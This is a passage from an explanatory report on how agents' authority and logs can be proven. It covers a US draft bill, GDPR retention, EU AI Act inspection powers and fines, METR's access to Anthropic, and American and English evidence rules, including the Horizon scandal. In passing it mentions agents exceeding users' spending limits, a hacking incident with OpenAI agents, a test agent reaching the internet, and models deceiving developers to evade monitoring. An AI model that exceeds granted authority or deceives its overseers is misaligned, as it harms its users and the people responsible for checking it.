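- The agent must record its actions for the user in real time and give her the records on request, except any she had told it to delete.
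- It may pass her authority to another company's agent only with her "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and that agent takes on the same duties.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, must identify or develop standards for delegation credentials that are limited in scope and easy to revoke, and for auditable records of agents' actions.

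The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. It also counts someone who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so its duties apply to her too.

The draft would provide better evidence than the AI Act of what authority the user granted. It defines a covered agent as one the user has authorised in a "documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", and NIST's standards could turn that documentation into something like a mandate. The rule on passing authority along would also help when agents delegate to other agents.

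But the company that offers the agent would still write the record. The draft's record-keeping duty sets no retention period and doesn't require an outside copy or protection against tampering, though later regulations or NIST's standards might add these requirements. The draft also gives the user, but not the shop, the right to see the records. If the shopper denies ordering the $140 toaster and has told her assistant to delete its history, the shop would need its own evidence.

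The bill also does not determine when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when a properly identified agent acts without permission, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. It does not address agents that control the user's browser and appear to the site as the user, as Comet does. The bill instead has agents enter through a separate interface, where a platform can identify them. That would produce much better evidence, but only from agents that choose to use the interface.

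The tracker PolicySoup, in *S. 5051 (119th)*, lists the bill as referred to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, with no hearings or amendments. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so this one will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it within weeks. Someone could then reintroduce it. Senate Democrats are debating how to establish rules for AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), but they may not choose this bill.

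### Retention and data protection

European data protection law is an obstacle to the simplest remedy for missing logs, which would be to keep everything for ten years. The restriction is justified because an email agent's log contains its user's messages and those of everyone who wrote to her, most of whom never agreed to have an AI company store them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (*data minimisation*) and keep that data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires (*storage limitation*). The UK has kept both principles. The AI Act does not override them. Its six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law, so records are not guaranteed to be kept for even six months.

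Under the GDPR, a company can refuse a request to erase data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim, or that another law obliges it to keep. A person can also ask a company to keep data about her that it no longer needs, if she needs it for her own legal claim. The rejected applicant could have used this right if she had known of the problem before September 1. These exceptions work best once a dispute is expected. It is much harder to justify storing millions of people's conversations for years because a few of them might sue.

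Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. Most disputes over a purchase depend on the mandate, the final order, the receipt and the few messages that set the limits. A company could keep these until the time for claims has passed and delete the rest of the conversation after some months. Storage would cost almost nothing, since a million of Figuera's receipts take up less than half a gigabyte. Choosing the messages is difficult, because software that selects them could drop decisive words, such as "but do not buy it" in Luitel's example.

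A company that keeps only a hash of a conversation cannot recover the conversation from it after deletion. The hash may also count as personal data if the company can link it to a customer.

Another option is for a complaint, a refused payment or a cancelled mandate to automatically stop the deletion of the relevant logs, much as a crash recorder locks its data when an airbag deploys. This would protect most people's privacy, because most actions never lead to a complaint. But it would not have helped the applicant, who had nothing to complain about until month eight.

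A signed copy of the decision on the day, including who approved it, would have protected her better. A recipient can keep such a copy for as long as she likes, and the GDPR does not apply to records kept for purely personal purposes. The employer can then delete its own log on schedule without destroying the only evidence. She would still have had to take the employer's word for the approval, but the employer could not have changed its account in November.

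## Regulators' powers to inspect and audit

The AI Act gives the rejected applicant no right to read the hiring agent's log, but it does let a regulator demand it. People often call such a power an "audit right". The term covers three different arrangements:

| Right | Who holds it | Usual trigger | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding records | A public authority | A request that states its reasons | The authority can fine the company but still lacks the file |
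| Inspecting or testing the system | A public authority, sometimes with outside experts | A complaint, a suspicion or a routine check | Officials can enter the premises, in some countries only with a judge's permission, or obtain the product and test it |
| Making the company hire an auditor | An auditor whom the company usually chooses and pays | The calendar, often once a year | The auditor reports what she could not check, and a regulator can fine the company |

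Testing depends least on the company's help, but it shows how the system behaves now, which may not be how it behaved on the day in dispute. The applicant controls none of the three, but under the AI Act she can complain to an authority, which then decides whether to act.

### Logs on request and incident reports

Article 21 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give a national authority access to the automatic logs the provider controls. The authority must explain its request but does not have to suspect a breach first. For hiring systems, this duty and the duty to keep the logs both start in December 2027.

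Article 21 covers only providers, so it does not help if the employer holds the logs. But the Act also relies on a 2019 EU regulation on *market surveillance authorities*, the national bodies that check whether products on sale meet EU rules. These authorities can demand relevant documents and data from deployers too. Regulators cannot use either power to recover a log that the employer deleted in September, two months before the applicant learned she had a reason to complain.

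Article 73 requires the provider to report a "serious incident" without being asked. The Act defines this as a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

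Unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent could count as a serious incident, but an agent's purchase of an unwanted toaster could not. The deadline also runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so it would not have helped during the roughly seven months before Anthropic noticed its January incident.

One rule in Article 73 helps preserve evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule does not mention logs, so a provider that left the software alone but let its logs expire on schedule could argue that it had complied.

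### Documentation, source code and tests

Article 74 gives a market surveillance authority full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. The authority can examine the source code only if other checks have failed or proved insufficient and it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

An authority could learn things from source code that no receipt can show, such as whether the harness drops some of the model's replies, as SWE-agent does, or whether an administrator can edit log entries without leaving a trace. But the code does not record what happened on March 1, when the agent rejected the applicant.

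The 2019 regulation also lets authorities make unannounced inspections and obtain products under a false identity. An authority could pose as a small employer, set up the hiring agent and submit invented applications. If the agent sent rejections before any had appeared on the recruiter's approval screen, that would be strong evidence of a defect, and the company would have had no chance to prepare. The company could still argue that the real employer used different settings, or that a June update changed the software.

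Regulators need enough skilled staff to use these powers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists delays in setting up national governance among the problems that made the original timetable too burdensome.

### The AI Office

Article 75 determines which regulator is in charge. In the amended version, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the European Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for the provider when the same company or group makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The same applies to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for critical infrastructure, regulated products and some systems that banks and police forces provide.

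If a chatbot maker sells a hiring agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the maker, but a national authority supervises the employer that uses the agent. If the agent comes from a start-up that rents the model from another company, the national authority supervises both the start-up and the employer.

A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If the authority asks three months after the rejection, the reply may come a month after the employer or provider has deleted its six-month-old log. Under Article 75a, the Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary, so a national authority would be wise to ask for such an order in its first letter.

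Under Article 75a the Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by binding decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct and not misleading. The Office can also inspect the company on site or remotely, order it to give access to its systems and explain them, and appoint outside auditors. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask the Office to explain its suspicions but cannot demand its case file or rule on whether the inspection is necessary.

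The AI Office has these strong powers to enforce the AI Act, which has no general rule that an agent must follow its user's instructions. If a shopping assistant runs on its maker's own model, the Office supervises the maker, but buying a $140 toaster despite a $100 limit probably doesn't breach the Act. The Office may use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply give the shopper the log for her lawsuit. It must publish its decisions on breaches, which could help someone with a similar complaint.

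The supplier of a rented model may hold independent copies of the agent's calls to the model. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must, within 30 days, send it whatever the Office considers relevant. It is unclear whether "information related to" a model includes stored copies of one customer's calls. A contract could settle this in advance. Under Article 25, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement could also require the supplier to keep the copies.

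### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

A job applicant who suspects discrimination might go to a national equality body. Article 77 lets such bodies see the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk uses such as hiring. The original article let them demand it directly from companies. Under the amended version, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents "without undue delay", obtaining them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

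Companies benefit from dealing with one authority instead of several, but the equality body now has to wait for another office, which could matter when a log is about to expire. If the documents do not settle whether someone broke the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. A test could be more useful than the documents, because discrimination often shows up only when a tester submits many applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name.

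### General-purpose models

Articles 91 and 92 cover the general-purpose models that many agents run on. Article 91 lets the Commission demand that a model's provider hand over the documentation the Act requires and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. If this is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It has had these powers since August 2, 2026.

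An evaluation could measure how often a model disregards a limit. Suppose the Office told a model 1,000 times to find a shirt "but do not buy it", and the model bought a shirt in 20 of those trials. The 2% failure rate would make the user in Luitel's example more believable. It would not prove that her purchase was one of the failures, because a different harness might have dropped her instruction before it reached the model. Articles 91 and 92 apply to the model's provider, so they do not cover the separate company that runs the harness.

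### What refusal costs

The fines depend on which law applies and on whether the company refuses to answer or answers falsely. The table gives the maximum as a share of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act also sets a fixed amount, which is the maximum if it is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two when the fine concerns an AI system.

| Demand | Refusal | False or misleading answer |
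|---|---|---|
| AI Office, about an AI system | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Commission, about a general-purpose model | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Commission, under the Digital Services Act | 1% | 1% |

The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies with a binding request or submits to an inspection. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for refusing would be €300 million, and the daily penalty could add about €1.4 million a day, or €137 million over 100 days.

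If the company in the first row of the table alters its log and hands it over, it can be fined at most €100 million for the false answer, a third of the maximum for refusing. The daily penalties may never begin either, because the Office thinks it has what it asked for. If the company is caught, it might face further fines for whatever it was hiding, but a careful reading of the altered log is unlikely to be enough to catch it.

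### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon's store. The AI Office's new powers closely resemble those the Commission already had under the DSA. The Commission can demand information, inspect premises, and order a platform to explain its algorithms and databases. It can also monitor a platform over time with the help of outside experts and order the platform to keep documents.

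One way the DSA goes further than the AI Act is that it lets the Commission demand information from other businesses that are likely to know about a suspected breach, including the platform's auditors. This helps the Commission check a company's own account.

Each very large platform must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services during the previous year and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and must explain what could not be checked. The platform later publishes the report. But the auditor examines whether the platform meets its duties under the DSA, such as assessing the risks its service creates, and so would have little reason to look at a single order.

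Under the DSA, national regulators can also approve researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. A platform must then give them the data they need, although it can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets. Researchers might use this access to study how often shopping agents on a large marketplace exceed their users' limits, but they could not use it to settle an individual user's dispute.

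Enforcing these rights can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A shop's logs might easily disappear in that time unless someone had ordered the shop to keep them.

### Data protection authorities

For an ordinary shopping or email agent, a data protection authority may be more useful than an AI regulator. Under the GDPR, it can demand any information it needs from a company, carry out an audit, and enter premises to examine equipment. These powers apply wherever a company processes personal data, so they cover many agents outside the high-risk class.

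The authority is still checking whether the company handled personal data lawfully, but this can involve asking what the assistant was permitted to do. If an assistant sends a customer's address to a shop she had excluded, the authority may need to establish what she had allowed. It has less to investigate if the assistant only overspends. The UK regulator has similar powers, and once it has formally demanded records, it is a crime to falsify or destroy them to keep them from the regulator.

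### American state laws

Three states have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The main duties in California and New York fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do not apply to a start-up that rents a model for its shopping assistant.

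SB 53 requires these developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also bans false statements about those risks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

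SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Philadelphia tip fits none of these descriptions, so Anthropic broke no SB 53 deadline when it failed to notice the tip for 72 days and then took nine more to tell the police.

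SB 53 contains a good rule on preservation. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators can still find out what it left out. The same rule for agent logs would let a company keep its customers' messages private without destroying them.

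New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, which large developers must obtain every year from 2028.

An auditor who checks a developer against its safety framework assesses the company as a whole. If the developer has promised that test agents will have no access to the live internet, she can look for agents that did, and might find something like the Philadelphia tip. If it has promised only "appropriate safeguards", she has little to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it, because companies do not make structured, standardised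 claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

This is a serious problem for audits of catastrophic risk, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. It is a smaller problem for audits of authority. A company can state precisely, for example, that every external email its agent sent in March was covered by a grant of authority, and an auditor can check that claim if the right records exist. A developer could already add such a claim to its framework.

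American regulators who want the log of one ordinary agent would more likely use older powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. If the company refuses, the Commission has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

### What deep voluntary access involves

Some AI companies let outsiders in without a legal duty. The evaluation group METR called for independent investigations of misbehaving agents after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to:

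- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- see complete transcripts or environments, so that they can reconstruct what happened
- interview the developer's staff

With this access, investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower early investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

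The request gives a good idea of how much a thorough inquiry needs. A receipt can show that an agent entered a server, but someone who worked on the system may know that the team had switched off a safeguard the day before. A dispute over one purchase would need much less. The complete transcript and an hour with the engineer who maintains the log would probably be enough.

Companies differ in how much access they offer, and one company's terms can change within weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only a company's own report cannot find an incident that the company left out.

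In October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In the first results, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could not keep this disagreement quiet without METR disclosing that something had been redacted.

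For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot examine.

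A regulator would often leave her in the same position, because the AI Act obliges authorities to protect trade secrets. Unlike a regulator, though, METR has no legal power to insist on access, so a company that dislikes one report can offer less access for the next, or none.

### Checking the company's records against outside ones

Regulators with the power to compel access can obtain information that never reaches a shop, bank or mail gateway, including the user's original instruction, the agent's failed attempts, the settings that control when logs expire, and the names of the people who can edit those logs. They can also question the engineers and compare their answers.

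The objection is that the company itself still writes most of what the authority receives, and Zhao's result on coverage applies to that material even if an official collects it. A company willing to deceive a court will probably deceive a regulator too.

Inspection is still useful because a company that falsifies its log has to keep the log consistent with its source code, its staff's answers and everyone else's records, and an authority can choose which of these to compare.

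The comparison works best in this order:

1. The authority orders the company to retain its records and to supply a hash of the complete log the same day, before the company knows which entries matter.
2. It collects outside records of the same events, such as rejection emails from applicants, receipts from shops or stored model calls from the model's supplier.
3. It compares the log with the outside records in both directions, as a financial auditor would to test completeness and occurrence.
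4. It runs the version of the harness that the company used at the time and checks whether the log matches what the software does.

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. Copying every job applicant's records might breach these limits. With the hash, the authority can leave the log with the company and still detect later changes.

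Suppose the hiring agent sent 10,000 rejections and the employer removed 1% of them from the log. If the authority obtains 300 rejection emails from randomly chosen applicants and looks each one up, the chance that it finds a missing entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the employer removed only the entry for the applicant who complained, the chance falls to 3%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose widespread editing than a single deletion. To check one disputed action, the authority needs an outside record of that action, which the applicant can supply here because she still has her rejection email.

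Getting outside records from businesses may be harder. The AI Act's powers are aimed mainly at the companies that make, sell or use the AI system, so a shop or an email host that merely dealt with the agent might be free to withhold its records. The DSA's power to question other businesses would be worth copying.

Some facts leave no trace outside the employer's own systems. The applicant's email proves that the agent rejected her, but whether a recruiter approved the rejection may be recorded only in the employer's log. The authority could ask the company that handles the employer's logins whether the recruiter was signed in at the time of the logged approval, and it could interview the recruiter. If the recruiter was on a flight without internet access when the log shows her clicking "approve", the entry is probably false, or someone else was using her account.

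## How courts admit and weigh machine records

Suppose the operator of the shopper's assistant has kept its log after all. The log contains a message from her account at 9:42 p.m. raising her limit from $100 to $150, and an order for the $140 toaster five minutes later. She denies sending the message and sues the operator.

Before an American jury can consider the log, the judge has to decide whether it is authentic, meaning it is what the operator claims, and whether the rule against hearsay keeps it out. If a party offers an expert's conclusions about the log, the judge also has to decide whether the expert's methods are reliable. The jury then decides what the log proves. The tests for admitting evidence are easier to meet than the burden of proving a case, so a judge can admit a log that the jury then finds unconvincing.

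### Authenticity

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find a log authentic, so a judge can admit a log even if she suspects it is false.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets the operator authenticate a log by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. An engineer could testify that the harness saves every message and tool call, and that the company uses these logs daily to fix faults. A court would probably accept this testimony, but it could be sincere and still wrong. For example, SWE-agent's harness drops some of the model's replies, and an engineer who had never compared its logs with an outside ledger might believe they were accurate.

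Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify the process in writing, so the engineer does not need to appear in court. The operator must give the shopper notice and let her inspect the log and the certificate before trial. The rule does not entitle her to inspect the harness, and the certifier can be the operator's own employee.

The certificate establishes only that the record is authentic. According to the official note to the rule, a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable" (quoted in Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

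### What a matching hash proves

Rule 902(14) applies the same procedure to copies. A technician copies the log from the operator's server, hashes both the original and the copy, and certifies that the hashes match. The match shows that the files are identical, so nobody has to bring the server to court.

A matching hash does not show what happened to the log before the technician computed the first hash. If she computed it three weeks after the purchase, the operator had three weeks to edit the file. If an outsider had held a copy of the hash since the night of the purchase, a match would rule out edits after that night, but it would still not show who wrote the entries or whether they are true and complete.

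A hash mismatch is weaker evidence of tampering than it may seem, because opening a log in a spreadsheet program and saving it again can change the hash without changing the text. An expert should compare the contents before alleging tampering.

### Hearsay, entry by entry

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a statement, so a record that a machine produces by itself is usually not hearsay.

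In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, a 2015 case about illegal re-entry, the defendant said that border agents had arrested him in Mexico. The government offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the GPS coordinates an agent had recorded. The Ninth Circuit held that the marker was not hearsay, because the program had placed and labelled it automatically. A marker placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. The judges accepted that machines can malfunction, but said that the rules on authentication address that concern.

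An agent's log mixes both kinds of material, so a court may have to classify its entries separately:

| Entry in the log | Source | Likely treatment if the operator offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and amount of the order | Harness | Not hearsay |
| "You can go up to $150" | Shopper's account | Not hearsay, if she sent it |
| "Customer confirmed by phone" | Support employee | Hearsay, unless an exception applies |
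| "The user approved the higher price" | Model | Probably not hearsay, but hard to place |

The message about $150 is not hearsay, because it gives permission rather than reporting a fact, and because the rules let a party use an opponent's own statements against her.

A court might admit the support employee's note under Rule 803(6), the business-records exception. Someone with knowledge of the events must have made the note at or near the time they happened, and the company must keep such notes as a regular practice. The judge must find it more likely than not that the note meets these conditions, which is a stricter test than the one for authenticity. The shopper can still keep the note out by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

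A note written after she complained would probably be excluded. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered a statement that its train driver, who had since died, gave two days after a crossing accident. The Supreme Court excluded it because the railway's business was running trains, and such statements were mainly useful for lawsuits.

The model's sentence is the hardest to classify. It reads just like the employee's note, and a court has at least as much reason to want to question its source. But a model is not a person, so the hearsay rule does not apply to its sentence, which may be easier to admit than the same words from an employee. The committee also thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI output. Furman explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

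The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Solum, 2026). Under his proposal, courts would use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

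This would work well in the toaster example. The operator could not use the model's sentence to prove that the shopper approved the price, though either side could use it to show what the model wrote. It is less clear how some of the exceptions would apply. For example, the business-records exception requires a source "with knowledge", and a court would have to decide whether a model can have knowledge.

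Whatever its label, the sentence is good evidence of what the model wrote but poor evidence of what the shopper wanted. It is also uncertain evidence of why the agent bought the toaster, because a model's stated reasons can leave out things that influenced its output.

### Proposed Rule 707

When an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the expert's methods are reliable. It is unclear whether the rule applies if the party presents the output without an expert, for instance through an employee who ran the system without knowing how it works.

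The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A revised version from May 2026 would apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The party would have to establish that the output:

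- will help the jury or judge
- has a basis in sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

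The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A shopping agent fits this definition, but most of its log does not resemble expert opinion, so a record that the agent ordered a toaster at 9:47 p.m. would fall outside the rule. The model's sentence about the higher price probably would too, since reporting that a customer agreed to something takes no expertise. Rule 707 would therefore not solve the problem Bellin identifies, at least for sentences like this one.

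The rule could apply to an AI system's analysis of logs. Suppose Anthropic offered Claude's review of its transcripts, without an expert witness, to prove that there had been no other serious incidents. Searching millions of transcripts and judging how serious each incident was looks much more like an expert's work.

Supporters of the rule argue that a party should not be able to avoid the test for experts by presenting AI evidence without one. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already do this, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department replied that existing rules are adequate and that the new one is "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A witness searched for cases in which someone offered a generative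 AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none, according to a statement in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026).

That search is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when no one objects to AI output, the judge may admit it without ever writing an opinion about it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raises a better objection, that the first draft might encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that the first draft would let parties use AI evidence without an expert. The revised draft largely meets this concern by ordinarily requiring one.

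The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the revised draft and to consult technical experts and litigators in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

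The committee scheduled the consultation for October 15, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The official account of the October discussion may not appear until spring 2027, because the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published the draft minutes of its previous autumn meeting with its papers for the following May. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

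Even if the rule never takes effect, a lawyer could use the questions in the committee's draft note to examine any agent's log. What records does the system keep and delete? Can anyone reproduce or audit the output? Have evaluators independent of the developer tested the system, and does the other side have access to it?

### Fabricated logs

The committee is also working on Rule 901(c), which would apply when a party claims that evidence was fabricated with generative AI. That party would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the claim. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

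The draft covers text as well as video, so it could apply if the operator used a language model to invent the shopper's message. It would not apply if an employee typed the fake message into the log by hand, even if the result were identical. The committee singled out generative AI because its forgeries are easy to make and hard to detect. That is a good reason to treat video differently, but it is weaker for text, which people have always been able to forge without AI.

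Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey by the courts' research centre had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The committee has put off a decision on this draft too.

### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This grew out of an older presumption about mechanical devices such as traffic lights, under which the police did not have to prove that every light worked.

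Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use statements it produced. Ordinary witness testimony could meet this requirement. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice, and the common-law presumption that computers were working properly applied again.

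The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, for theft and false accounting. Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

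The presumption that computers work correctly was only part of the cause of the wrongful Horizon convictions. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. But the presumption made those failures far more damaging, because defendants had to produce evidence of faults that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could find. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* described the presumption as "proved flawed" by the scandal.

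Reform has been slow. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) announced proposals that a group of lawyers and computer scientists sent to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020. The ministry opened its own consultation in January 2025 with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to amend the Victims and Courts Bill, and one amendment would have brought back section 69 (UK Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill*).

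By March the debate had turned to handling computer evidence through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts manage cases. Lord Beamish objected that this "leaves in place the absurdity" of presuming computers reliable, and asked the government to address civil cases too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The presumption was still in force then. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister, Lord Stockwood, who promised to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion" but did not firmly commit to abolishing the presumption.

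EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, reports that the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence generated by software but exclude evidence that a device merely captured or recorded. An operator could argue that its harness logs fall under this exclusion because the harness merely records what the agent does. Courts should reject that argument, since a harness can drop or alter messages, but a law that explicitly covered such logs would be safer.

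English hearsay law would be a smaller obstacle to admitting the operator's log than American hearsay law. In civil cases hearsay is admissible, and the judge decides how much weight to give it. In criminal cases, if a machine's output depends on information from a person, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate.

### Challenging a system without access to it

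The English presumption is easy to displace in principle. EWI explains that if someone shows the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that evidence of a possible fault is unlikely to be available without access to the system. American law has no identical presumption, but a shopper faces a similar difficulty once the operator's engineer has signed a certificate.

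A log's overall accuracy does not show how likely it is to be right in a disputed case, because users who dispute orders are not a random sample of all users. Suppose an AI assistant handles 10 million orders a year and its log misstates the user's limit in one order out of 100,000, or 100 orders in total. If all 100 of those users complain, and another 300 users falsely deny limits they set, the log is wrong in 25% of the 400 disputed cases, even though the operator can truthfully tell the court that it is 99.999% accurate overall.

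A challenger who cannot inspect the system should therefore look for a specific conflict between its records and something outside it. The shopper might have a train ticket and phone records showing that she was in a tunnel without a signal at 9:42 p.m. She can also ask the court to order the operator to produce a few documents that bear directly on the entry:

- the list of known faults in the harness
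- changes to the software in the weeks around the purchase
- the names of people and programs able to edit the log
- similar complaints from other customers

Such a request is much harder to refuse as excessive than one for all the source code. The complaints may be the most valuable item. The Post Office told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and each, acting alone, had little chance of proving otherwise.

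PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues for moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and the software's developers. This is fair where one side controls the system, but requiring full proof for every till receipt would make simple cases slow and expensive. As a compromise, courts could keep presuming that the system worked correctly for routine records, and drop that presumption when the other side identifies a specific conflict or the party relying on the system will not disclose its known faults.

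### Comparing a signed log with a shop's receipt

Now suppose the shopper's lawsuit has two exhibits, the operator's signed log and a receipt signed by the shop. The receipt lists the item and the price.

| Question | Operator's log | Shop's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? | The engineer's certificate is probably enough | A signature check is probably enough, with evidence that the key belongs to the shop |
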